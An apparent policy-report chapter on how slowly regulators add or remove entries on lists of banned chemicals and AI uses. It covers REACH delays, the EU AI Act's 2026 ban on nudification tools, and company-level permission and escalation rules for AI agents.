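Hermann and colleagues work for ClientEarth and the European Environmental Bureau, which campaign for more restrictions, but they took their dates from official registers. They followed 22 chemicals and groups of chemicals that the Commission had named as priorities in April 2022. This is where the files stood four years later:

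| Stage | Time REACH allows | Files in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has announced a proposal | No limit | 7 |
| Officials are preparing the proposal | 12 months | 1 |
| ECHA's committees are assessing it | 12 months, or 15 with an extension | 1 |
| The Commission is drafting, or the member states have yet to approve | 3 months for the draft, no limit for the vote | 7 |
| Finished | | 6 |

Five of the six finished files became restrictions. The other was the proposal on disposable nappies, which the Commission closed without acting.

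The seven files at the top of the table show that noticing a harm doesn't guarantee an assessment. Officials had already named these chemicals as priorities and expected to start work on most of them by 2023. One file covers ortho-phthalates, the family of softeners that includes DEHP. The Commission has been waiting for France to finish classifying some of their hazards, although the Commission's plan did not make the restriction depend on that work.

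Assessment went fairly smoothly by comparison. Of the 14 files already under way in 2022, 12 got through ECHA's committees. The longest delays came afterwards, when the Commission had three months to draft each restriction and never met the deadline. For the five restrictions now in force, it was between 13 and 47 months late, and about 25 months on average. Without the slowest, on lead in PVC, the average is about 20 months. These averages leave out the files that are still waiting, one of which, on the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus, was already 41 months late.

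Hermann and colleagues estimate that delays to six files caused about 98,000 tonnes of pollution, including more than 84,000 tonnes of lead from shooting and fishing. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that each restriction would have stopped all releases as soon as the Commission's three months were up. In practice, restrictions must first be voted on, and they come with transition periods and exemptions.

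### Why the Commission is late

The Commission says it has to analyse new information that companies send while it is drafting restrictions. Hermann and colleagues call these submissions a well-known tactic, in which companies withhold facts about costs and alternatives from ECHA and then present them to the Commission. Member states also argue at length about politically sensitive files, such as lead in ammunition.

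Announcing a restriction can cause delay. When ECHA recommends substances of very high concern, it no longer considers chemicals that are due for a restriction under the 2022 plan. If the restriction then doesn't start, as happened with one flame retardant, the chemical goes through neither procedure.

The European Ombudsman investigated the equivalent delay in authorisation, where companies ask to go on using a listed substance. The Commission again has three months to draft a decision after ECHA's committees give their opinions. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* reports that the Commission took 14.5 months on average, and that some procedures took up to 54 months from those opinions to the final decision. Companies that had applied on time could keep using the substance throughout.

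The Commission told the European Ombudsman that three months was unrealistic, and gave several reasons:

- Two of its departments, one for the environment and one for industry, draft the decisions jointly and have to agree.
- It had received unexpectedly large batches of applications.
- It had put every pending file on hold while it waited for the EU courts to rule on lead pigments and chromium trioxide.
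- ECHA's committees nearly always give positive opinions, so an applicant whom the Commission refused might sue.
- It sounds out the member states before it finishes a draft, because they have to approve it.

The Ombudsman replied that the Commission's internal organisation can't excuse a missed legal deadline. If an application leaves serious doubt, the Commission should refuse it promptly instead of discussing it for months. Sounding out the member states might add to the delay and make the process less transparent. In June 2025 the Ombudsman upheld a finding of maladministration.

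A sudden rush of applications reasonably excuses some of the delay in authorisation, but it doesn't explain why the Commission is also late with restrictions, of which there are only a few each year. The Commission has nevertheless become more cautious about adding substances to the authorisation list and increasingly prefers restrictions. This may only shift the delays from one process to the other.

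### A ban that took less than a year

The Commission published its overdue first review of the AI Act's lists on 20 May 2026, after legislators had already agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes a bill to simplify the AI Act |
| Late December 2025 | The chatbot Grok gains a new image-editing feature |
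| 15 January 2026 | 57 members of the European Parliament call for a ban |
| 11 February 2026 | A Council document includes French and Spanish wording for one |
| 13 and 26 March 2026 | The Council and then the Parliament adopt their positions on the bill |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on the ban |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the law |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

Both governments and parliamentarians can claim to have proposed the ban. The Spanish government says it put the idea forward in January with French support, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026). The 57 parliamentarians made their appeal in the same month, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). In February the two governments suggested wording, which Stieffatre quotes in *France and Spain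 want to amend AI Act*. The ban did not come from the Commission, which normally proposes EU legislation. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, it was never meant to be part of the negotiations on the bill.

The harm became hard to overlook when people used a new feature of Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI builds into the social network X, to undress real women and girls in photographs. The research group AI Forensics estimated that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone. In March the Commission confirmed that the AI Act did not ban even apps that generate child abuse imagery, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). It could have argued that existing rules were enough, since it had already opened an investigation of X under another law.

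Legislators also had a suitable bill in front of them. Still, in early February, *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that there might be legal limits on adding a prohibition to it, and members of the Parliament were divided. The bill also postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, so it had to pass before then. According to The Next Web, France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block it unless it included the ban, which gave anyone who wanted the postponement a good reason to accept the ban quickly. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

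If the proposal had been to list a less visible harm, such as software that quietly excludes job applicants, there would have been no scandal to prompt it, and four governments probably would not have delayed a bill for it.

The ban also looks slower if counted from June 2019, when an app called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its maker withdrew it within days. The EU adopted the AI Act five years later without banning such apps. By this count, the ban took about seven and a half years, nearly all of them before the Grok scandal.

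Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, give some idea of the harm in the meantime. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The count includes names in old search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

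### What happened on the first day

When the EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December, nine of the ten leading "nudifier" sites were still online. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have closed. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The Commission had formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading.

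One day is too short to judge enforcement. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, adds that nobody can verify the sites' safeguards, so an authority will have to investigate before it can fine them. But the sites had more than four months between the law's publication and the date it applied, and most of them evidently didn't leave in that time. For services that operate from outside the EU, the date a ban applies may be a poor guide to when it starts to protect anyone.

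### Rules that moved the other way

The same law delayed the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules were delayed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise them, and because applying the rules on time would have raised costs too much.

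This is lag in the fourth stage, after legislators have noticed the harm, assessed it and decided what to do. It is partly justified, because a company can't easily meet a requirement for accurate software before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy, and a rule without inspectors mostly burdens the companies that obey voluntarily. But the job applicants and employees whom Annex III was meant to protect will have waited 40 months for that protection after the AI Act entered into force.

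A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a supplier that puts a recruitment system on the market in November 2027 can still sell the same version to new employers in 2029. Public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

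How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change. Suppliers update AI systems often, so a strict reading would end most exemptions within months. A lenient reading would let a supplier replace the underlying model several times and call each replacement routine maintenance. Either way, suppliers will have a reason to avoid changes they would have to describe as significant, including some that would make their software safer.

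### Two years of delay, measured in AI progress

AI systems change a great deal during delays of this length. The evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) finds that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

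At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons double nearly seven times during a two-year delay (24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.67) and become about 100 times longer (2^6.67 ≈ 100). The table applies the same calculation to other delays.

| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's legal deadline for a draft | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Its average for a draft authorisation decision | 14.5 | 4.0 | 16 times |
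| The postponement of the Annex III rules | 16 | 4.4 | 22 times |
| Its average delay on finished restrictions, roughly | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |
| A restriction that meets every deadline | 30 | 8.3 | 320 times |

If the current pace continued for two years, models that now manage tasks of up to 27 hours would manage tasks of about 2,700 hours, or 17 months of full-time work. If progress slowed to one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks they can manage would grow only elevenfold in that time, rather than about a hundredfold.

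AI wouldn't necessarily do a hundred times as much harm as a result. Time horizons measure the length of the tasks a model can finish, mostly in software, and many barred decisions take little time. A model that can already read an attendance record and recommend a dismissal doesn't become a hundred times more dangerous to employees when it can also work for a month on its own. The Grok scandal arose because a company added an image-editing feature without adequate safeguards, and it had little to do with longer tasks.

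The harm from automated decisions depends on how many there are, how often they are wrong and how much each mistake hurts. Suppose software decides 1,000 dismissals a year and gets 5% wrong, so 50 are unjustified. Two years later, better software gets 1% wrong. If employers let it decide 2,000 dismissals a year, 20 will be unjustified, but if they let it decide 20,000 because it has improved, 200 will be. Progress in AI can therefore reduce or increase the harm, and a regulator can't tell which from the time horizon alone.

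Progress in AI makes evidence out of date. A two-year-old study of AI systems may describe products that nobody sells any more, whereas ECHA's opinion on a chemical still describes the same molecule after a two-year delay. When the Commission published its review in May 2026, the newest incidents in it were a year old. At METR's rate, the time horizon of AI systems doubles more than three times in a year, which is about a tenfold increase.

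Progress also changes which decisions a company could hand over. In March 2025, when time horizons were about an hour, a drafter might reasonably have pictured software that scores an employee and leaves the rest to a manager. An agent that can work for 27 hours could perhaps search the employee's messages, compare them with the records of 50 colleagues, write the case for dismissal and prepare replies to an appeal. An entry that regulates "scoring tools" would not cover most of this work, but an entry that names the dismissal would still apply. The longer a list takes to change, the more its drafters should describe decisions and their effects instead of current software.

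### Entries that outlive their reason

Acting quickly is also risky. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a prohibition when France and Spain proposed theirs, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. France wanted to ban any system that generates child abuse material, but for sexual images of adults, the French and Spanish wording covered only systems intended to produce them. It would have missed a general image generator whose maker did nothing to stop people from using it to undress adults in images, though the harm such a tool could do was already clear from Grok.

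The final text covers such generators if they lack reasonable safeguards. It also allows medical treatment of patients who can't consent, and harmless uses such as virtual fitting rooms that don't expose intimate parts. Legislators were therefore able to correct some serious flaws in the wording in five months. But the harm was unusually clear, and they would find it much harder to define a barred decision in lending or housing so quickly.

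The law that added this ban also narrowed two older rules. The AI Act's definition of a "safety component" was so unclear that systems risked being classed as high-risk without good reason. Legislators therefore excluded software that only improves convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The second rule had required companies since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI, which was a particular burden on small firms. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Neither rule barred AI from making a decision, but both show that correcting even an acknowledged mistake can require a new law.

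Some rules last for decades after the reason for them has weakened. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. This made some sense for heavy steam engines that frightened horses. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk in front until 1896, when Parliament exempted light vehicles. By then, engineers in Germany and France had been building petrol cars for about a decade.

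It isn't obvious whether adding an entry late does more harm than removing one late. In the benefits office example, the early software did 3,700 units of harm a year and the staff did 500. If banning that software took 30 months, claimants would suffer 8,000 units of avoidable harm (3,200 a year for 2.5 years). Later, better software with monthly checks did 112 units a year. If lifting the ban also took 30 months, the avoidable harm would be 970 units (388 a year for 2.5 years), about an eighth as much.

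That comparison assumes that somebody starts the procedure to lift the ban as soon as the software is good enough. Employers who would save money have a reason to ask, but the claimants whom better software would help may not know what they are missing, and staff whose jobs depend on the ban may defend it. If nobody acted, the unnecessary ban would take about 21 years to do as much harm as the late one. Britain took about 31 years to drop its requirement that someone walk in front of a moving car.

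## Adding, narrowing and removing entries

Britain needed a new Act of Parliament each time it relaxed the rule that someone had to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Other lists are easier to change, and who can change them depends on the method used.

### Who can change a list

| Route | Example | Who decides | Main safeguard | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Article 5 of the AI Act | The Parliament and the Council | Public debate and votes | Usually years |
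| Amendment by the Commission | Annex III | The Commission | The Parliament or the Council can object | Months, once the Commission acts |
| Expert committees, then a political vote | REACH restrictions, the Stockholm Convention | Governments | Scientific opinions | Often five years or more |
| Automatic addition | REACH entries 28 to 30 | In effect, whoever classifies the substance | Scrutiny of the classification | About two years after classification |
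| Emergency listing | REACH's safeguard clause | One member state, then the Commission | A deadline for approval | Immediate |
| Expiry | Time-limited exemptions | Nobody, unless someone renews | The end date | On the date |

Legislation is the right route for a ban that restricts what everyone may do, because voters can hold legislators responsible for it. But passing the ban this way requires a suitable bill, and there may not be one for years.

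The Commission can amend Annex III much faster. It consults experts from the member states and adopts the change, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The European Commission's *Article 97* gives it this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. According to the EU AI Act site, Article 7, which sets the conditions for amendments, starts to apply on 2 December 2027. If that is right, the Commission has only 20 months to use the power before the first renewal. If either institution blocked the renewal, only legislation could change Annex III. The yearly reviews of both lists would also end, because RGPD's *Article 112 Evaluation and review* ties them to the same period.

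Expert committees are slower, but their advice is harder to ignore. Under the Stockholm Convention, a country proposes a chemical for listing, and a committee of 31 experts examines it in three stages, usually a year apart. The treaty's members then decide whether to list it at a meeting held every two years. A country that can't accept the new entry may opt out within a year, which makes agreement easier but leaves gaps in the ban.

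REACH lets a member state restrict a chemical immediately in an emergency. The Commission then has 60 days to approve or reject the measure, and if it approves, the state has three months to start the ordinary EU procedure. France used this power in 2013 against ammonium salts in cellulose insulation, which can give off ammonia in damp houses, and an EU restriction followed in 2016. The AI Act lets authorities take a dangerous system off the market, but neither of its lists has an emergency route for adding entries. Such a route would be useful for a list of barred decisions if, for example, a faulty update made widely used software recommend thousands of unjustified dismissals.

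An end date takes effect without a further decision. One exemption from entry 30 ended on 1 June 2013, although the Commission did not propose deleting its wording until 2026.

### How nitrous oxide gets onto the list

Entries 28, 29 and 30 of REACH's Annex XVII stop companies from supplying the public with substances that cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. Their appendices name the substances, and the Commission updates them when the EU's classifications change. The 2026 update includes nitrous oxide, the gas in cans of whipped cream, and works as follows:

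1. **Classification.** On 2 April 2025 the Commission classified nitrous oxide as a substance presumed to harm human reproduction.
2. **Drafting.** The Commission prepared a regulation to add it to the appendix for entry 30, using REACH's shortcut for consumer products, which bypasses ECHA's committees.
3. **Comments.** The public could comment from 9 January to 6 February 2026, according to Europalov's *REACH-forordningen*. The EU's trading partners had until 20 March, as the WTO's *Notification* (2026) shows.
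4. **Exemptions.** The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2026) allows whipped cream and other food made with the gas. It also allows cartridges of up to 18 grams for home cooks, with a limit of 90 grams in total, or five of the largest cartridges. In this early draft, officials had not decided whether that meant 90 grams per sale or per day, or whether to set a minimum age.
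5. **Scrutiny.** A later draft went to the Council on 9 July. At the end of August, the Commission still counted the update, which covers 26 groups of substances, among those awaiting scrutiny, according to ChemRadar's *EU Releases Latest REACH Restrictions Roadmap* (2026).
6. **Application.** The ban on nitrous oxide is due to apply from 1 February 2027, the day its classification takes effect and 22 months after the Commission adopted it.

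So "automatic" addition still involves drafting, comments and scrutiny by politicians, but nobody has to argue again about whether the substance is dangerous enough to ban. This makes it efficient. ChemRadar, for example, lists two earlier updates since April 2022, which covered 29 and 19 groups of substances.

But the exemptions show what a full assessment might have found at the start. The July draft, the European Commission's *Verordnung (EU) .../... der Kommission zur Änderung der Verordnung (EG) Nr. 1907/2006* (2026), adds an exemption for amateur motor racing, where drivers use nitrous oxide to boost their engines. Officials feared that a ban would push drivers from organised events into uncontrolled ones. The exemption covers only competitors in countries that issue or recognise personal licences for this use. The draft also requires a review of the food exemption if the EU's food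 safety agency changes its view of the gas.

### Industry's objection

Cefic complains that automatic triggers make the scope of a restriction "a moving target". It cites a proposed restriction on skin allergens in textiles that could eventually cover more than 1,000 substances, because each new classification would add to the list. ECHA's enforcement forum warned that this restriction could be hard to enforce, partly because inspectors would have to test for so many substances.

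Companies get some warning because classification is a public procedure that often takes years. But the final step can be quick. The Nanotechnology Industries Association (2025) reports that the Commission adopted the previous update on 8 August 2025 and that its restrictions applied from 1 September.

The strongest support for Cefic's objection comes from fishing weights. Entry 30 has covered lead since 2017, but it doesn't apply to articles, meaning objects whose shape matters more to their function than their chemistry does. In *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX amending Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2026), the European Commission reasons that a fishing weight works because lead is heavy, whatever its shape, so it may not be an article. If it isn't, the law had already banned the sale of lead weights to amateur anglers, apparently by accident. ECHA had separately studied which fishing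 tackle to restrict and how long makers needed to adapt. The draft therefore exempts all fishing weights from entry 30. The Commission adopted the specific restriction on 12 November, according to its *Commission restricts lead in fishing weights and lures* (2026).

A set period for requesting exemptions reduces such surprises. Under a deal on cosmetics rules reported by Parapolitika, companies will have up to 12 months after a substance is newly classified to ask to keep using it.

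Under the AI Act, AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is generally high-risk if product law requires an outside body to check that product. When legislators change which products need a check, they automatically change which AI systems are high-risk.

A list of barred decisions could work similarly by covering every official decision that people can appeal to a tribunal. Each new right of appeal would then add a decision to the list. But a ministry that wanted to automate parking permits might oppose a right of appeal against refusals just to keep those decisions off the list. When entries are added automatically, people who oppose an entry have a reason to oppose whatever triggers it, even if the trigger is useful in itself, as a right of appeal is.

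### How entries leave a list

Under Article 7(3) of the AI Act, the Commission may remove a use from Annex III only if the use no longer poses "any significant risks" to fundamental rights, health or safety, and the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection (RGPD, *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*).

Read strictly, the second condition seems to allow a use to be removed only if another law protects people equally well, because every removal ends some legal duties. A more sensible reading is that people lose no protection when a safeguard is removed if the risk it addressed has disappeared. Even then, the Commission would have to know that the risk had disappeared permanently, and that the safeguards weren't the only thing keeping it low.

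Legislators have used a similar test to narrow the rules. For AI in regulated products, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product law protects people at least as well, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. This test is much easier to apply because it involves comparing two sets of rules, without forecasting how AI will behave.

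When regulators remove an entry from a chemical list, it is seldom because the substance has turned out to be safe. The 2026 update, for instance, deletes six entries for boron compounds and replaces them with new ones. In 2011 the EU deleted REACH's entry on PFOS, a PFAS chemical, because the restriction had moved to its law on persistent pollutants.

Titanium dioxide left the EU's list of classified substances because of a faulty assessment. In 2016, France's safety agency proposed classifying the white pigment as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's risk committee supported only the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, which does not trigger the consumer ban, and the Commission adopted that in 2019. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the committee had not considered every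 relevant factor when it assessed a key study. The judges thought the lower court had gone too far by deciding a scientific question about particle density itself, but they upheld its annulment. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirmed in December that the classification no longer applies, though this does not show that inhaling the powder is safe.

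Saccharin is a better example of an entry removed because of new evidence. The US National Toxicology Program listed the sweetener as a suspected carcinogen in 1981 because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. The program removed it in 2000, after researchers found that the tumours arose in a way that doesn't apply to people and that human studies showed no clear link with cancer. California took it off its own list of carcinogens the next year. The human studies were possible because millions of people went on using saccharin after Congress stopped a proposed ban in 1977 and required warning labels.

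### Evidence about a decision AI may not make

Banning AI from making a decision on its own prevents us from collecting the kind of evidence that cleared saccharin. If software never dismisses anyone on its own, there is no record of how well it does so, and its performance can't justify taking dismissals off the list. At least three methods can provide some evidence, but each has a serious weakness.

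One is to record what the software recommends without acting on it, as in the earlier example of an insurer's scan requests. This harms nobody, but many mistakes remain hidden. Suppose managers consider dismissing 1,000 employees, and the software's recommendation differs from the manager's decision in 100 cases. In 60 of these, the manager keeps an employee the software recommended dismissing. A year later, 45 of the 60 are doing well, so the software was wrong about them, and the manager was wrong about the other 15. In the remaining 40 cases, the manager dismisses someone the software recommended keeping, and nobody can see how that person would have done. The software made fewer mistakes than the managers only if more than 35 of those 40 dismissals were unjustified. Independent experts would have to investigate all 40 to find out.

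Recorded recommendations can also miss rare disasters. The benefits office's software had a 1 in 20 chance each year of a faulty update that caused thousands of errors. Two years of records would have about a 90% chance (0.95²) of including no such update, and the office would need 59 years of records for a 95% chance of including at least one. Testers can feed the software faulty data to see whether anyone notices, but they can only test for faults they have thought of.

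Supervised trials, such as those in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, can show what happens when software makes decisions itself. In a sandbox, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith won't face fines under the Act, though it must compensate anyone it harms. But a sandbox doesn't lift a ban in another law, such as a national rule on dismissals, so legislators would have to write an exception for trials into the entry. Companies are also likely to be more careful under supervision than afterwards. For tests in real conditions outside a sandbox, the Act requires that someone can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This is a good rule, but it means that these tests provide the least evidence about irreversible decisions, where removing an entry by mistake would do the most harm.

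Regulators can also compare results with places that don't have the ban. In health insurance, researchers could compare how often independent reviewers overturn refusals in Texas and in a state that lets software refuse treatment. If the figures were 30% in Texas and 40% in the other state, the ban might be helping. But patients in the two states may differ in how often they appeal and why, and a national insurer may follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would leave no difference to measure. The method also depends on people in places without the ban being exposed to the risk, and it stops working once most places have copied the ban.

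The methods work better in sequence. Recorded recommendations can show which cases are safe enough for a trial, and evidence from elsewhere can reveal problems that a small trial would miss.

### Housing benefit: an entry from proposal to expiry

The European Commission's review mentions reports of an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefit for fraud and led to unnecessary investigations. Suppose legislators respond in 2027 by proposing that no AI system may suspend a household's housing benefit on its own. They need evidence of how badly a wrong suspension hurts people, such as how many tenants fall behind with the rent and lose their homes. They don't need the software's error rate yet, but they do need to state their reason for the entry, which is that they expect software to make more harmful mistakes than caseworkers.

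Legislators list the decision from January 2028 until December 2031. The entry requires benefit offices to record the software's recommendation in every case and hide it from the caseworker until she has decided. Without this requirement, legislators would have learned nothing new by the time the entry expires in 2031.

In 2030 a panel re-examines 2,000 of the cases from scratch, without knowing what the software or the caseworker concluded. It finds these errors:

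| Suspected problem | Cases | Software's errors | Caseworkers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office is paying the same claim twice | 1,000 | 4 | 20 |
| The tenant has an undeclared partner | 1,000 | 150 | 100 |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. They justify a trial for double payments but not for undeclared partners, where the software would have to interpret things like a shared address or a second name on a parcel.

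For six months, three offices let the software suspend double payments by itself. They restore the money within two days if a tenant objects, and they end the trial if more than 1% of any month's suspensions prove wrong. The trial provides information that the records couldn't, including whether tenants manage to reach anyone when the software makes a mistake. If it goes well, legislators narrow the entry so that it no longer covers double payments.

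The rest of the entry is due to expire at the end of 2031. To renew it, its supporters need a new study comparing caseworkers with current software, because the version in the 2030 study will be out of date. If caseworkers still make fewer harmful mistakes, legislators renew the entry for another four years. If the software now does better and regular checks would catch a faulty update, they let the entry expire.

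An entry's end date is hardest to handle when nobody has produced good evidence. Automatic expiry would give offices that wanted to automate a reason to keep poor records, but automatic renewal might keep the entry in force after its justification had gone, as happened with the walking escort. The best default is for the entry to expire only if the offices have supplied the required records. Tenants have no lobbyists and may not know about the end date, so they shouldn't lose their protection because an office kept no files.

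### Entries that accuracy can't remove

Now suppose that legislators had instead listed the same decision because a tenant who may lose her home should be able to get an answer from someone responsible for the decision. The panel's figures would then show how many mistakes the entry causes, but not whether its purpose still required a person. Software that makes four errors in 1,000 cases leaves four tenants with wrong suspensions, and they need someone who can explain or correct the decision even if the other 996 were right.

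Removing the entry on suspending payments requires evidence about accountability. An inspector could have test callers challenge suspensions and see whether they reach a named official who understands the reasons and can restore the payments. If they reliably do, a person may no longer need to approve each suspension, even if the software is no more accurate than before.

If legislators believe that the tenant has a right to another person's judgement, passing such a test can't justify removing the entry. A more accurate model doesn't provide that judgement, and an official who answers the phone afterwards can't provide it before the money stops. To remove the entry, legislators would have to decide that tenants no longer have the right, or let them waive it. Such an entry should therefore be in legislation, like Article 5, and have no end date, so that the right can't lapse through oversight.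 Entries based on performance are better suited to a list like Annex III, which officials can change as the evidence changes.

Some entries will have both reasons behind them, and supporters of a ban may discover the second only after better software has undermined the first. If the entry states its original reason, they can still defend the ban using the second, but they should have to win a vote on it.

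## Lists that companies draw up for themselves

A company can write its own list of decisions that its AI agents may not make, even before a law requires one, and that list can be far more specific than a statute. California's SB 947 covers every employer in the state, so it has to address automated decision systems in general. A single employer can specify that the agent in its personnel department may read attendance records and draft letters, but may not send mail from the department's address, close a payroll account or spend more than €500.

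### Withholding permissions

A company can also prevent a breach instead of punishing it. An agent acts through other software, such as a mail server or a payment system, and can do only what its account there allows. If the account can't send mail, the agent can't email a dismissal letter. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting that a company can adjust for each task and tool. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, suggests, for instance, that an agent might have to ask permission when it needs payment details.

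*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to order these checks. The software first blocks every action on a "deny" list, then allows every action on an "allow" list, and sends the rest to a person. A person therefore reviews any action the company forgot to list. If legislators forget to ban an action, by contrast, it is legal. However, a short "allow" list can cause approval fatigue.

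Permissions control an agent's actions better than they control its judgements. The agent that filled ten interview slots from 400 applicants never sent a rejection, so taking away its permission to send them would not have helped the other 390. The employer would have had to block the agent from the interview calendar until a person had set the cut-off.

A company can change its list within days. If an update makes an agent recommend unjustified dismissals, the employer can remove the agent's access the same afternoon, while a REACH restriction takes 30 months even when everyone meets the deadlines. But a company can also loosen its list as quickly as it can tighten it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) would require a person to approve and document every increase in an agent's autonomy, which would still let staff tighten the rules at once.

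A private list usually doesn't bind outsiders such as suppliers, which is why Hacker and Holweg want a statutory one for the biggest transactions. An employee may also have no claim against an employer that broke only an internal rule.

### When an agent must stop and ask

A company cannot list every action in advance, so it also needs a general rule for the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a rule under which an agent must ask a person if its chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own. For example, a shop might set the level at 90% and the spending limit at €500.

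| Action | Estimated chance of being right | Reversible? | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order printer paper | 98% | Yes, the supplier accepts returns | €180 | The agent goes ahead |
| Refund a customer who reports a missing parcel | 80% | Yes, the shop can bill the customer again | €40 | The agent asks, because its confidence is too low |
| Send an employee a dismissal letter | 99% | No | Almost nothing | The agent asks, because the action is irreversible |

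If the paper cost €600, the agent would have to ask about that too.

The shop can calculate the confidence level below which the agent should ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that the best level is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If checking a refund takes €4 of a clerk's time and a wrong refund costs €40, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 90% (1 − 4/40). If a manager's review of a dismissal costs €50 and a wrong dismissal costs €50,000, the level rises to 99.9%. A company should therefore set a separate level for each type of action.

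The formula assumes that the person always gives the right answer and that the agent can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the second assumption on eight AI models, using records of human decisions about matters such as loans, hotel bookings and abusive comments. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. They also differed in how readily they asked for help. GPT-5-mini asked about half the time when its accuracy was around 53%, while GPT-5-nano asked that often even when its accuracy was 91%.

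Overconfidence can wipe out the savings. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds and puts its chance of being right at 95% each time. If that estimate is correct, it makes 50 errors, which cost €2,000, while asking every time would cost €4,000. If it is right only 80% of the time, it makes 200 errors, which cost €8,000.

The models got much better at choosing between acting and asking when they were told how serious an error would be and given more time to reason. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from about 65% to 87%. The strongest current models may do better than the ones in the study, but a company can only find out by testing the model it uses, and it should test again whenever it switches models.

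The condition on irreversible actions works even if the agent misjudges its own accuracy, but someone has to decide beforehand which actions are irreversible. *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents contact people, has developers flag these actions, which include transferring money and deleting databases. Roitman also counts sending emails as irreversible. An office agent that had to ask before every email would keep interrupting its user, so a company might require approval only for messages that change somebody's rights or make a commitment.

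### Where software developers draw the line

Employees who work with AI every day might seem the best people to draw up a company's list. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, what they did not want it to handle, and why. They emailed 8,000 people and received 1,193 responses. After they removed incomplete, careless and uninformative ones, 448 developers remained, with 1,535 answers about particular tasks. The researchers placed each answer on a scale according to the most autonomy the developer would accept:

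1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, which takes effect only if the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
5. AI decides and acts by itself.

About 74% of the answers fell in the first three levels, 10% in the fourth and 16% in the fifth. Developers were most willing to hand over testing and security scans to AI. For design and planning they mostly wanted only suggestions, because they thought a mistake could derail a whole project. They often wanted no AI in mentoring or sensitive conversations with clients, which they saw as relationships between people.

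Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One said that approving code "puts my name on it". Developers who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less willing to let AI make the decisions. But developers were more willing to let AI decide when a task demanded more mental effort.

These are good reasons for designing jobs with care, but a company shouldn't simply turn them into a list. A developer may want to keep writing code because she enjoys it, and may gladly give up a tedious security check that protects thousands of customers. Difficult tasks may also need a person's judgement most. The answers also varied greatly between individuals. The type of task, the developers' feelings about it and their measured traits explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy they accepted from AI, while adding other differences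 between individuals raised this to 49%. If a company left the choice to each developer, two colleagues might follow different rules for the same software.

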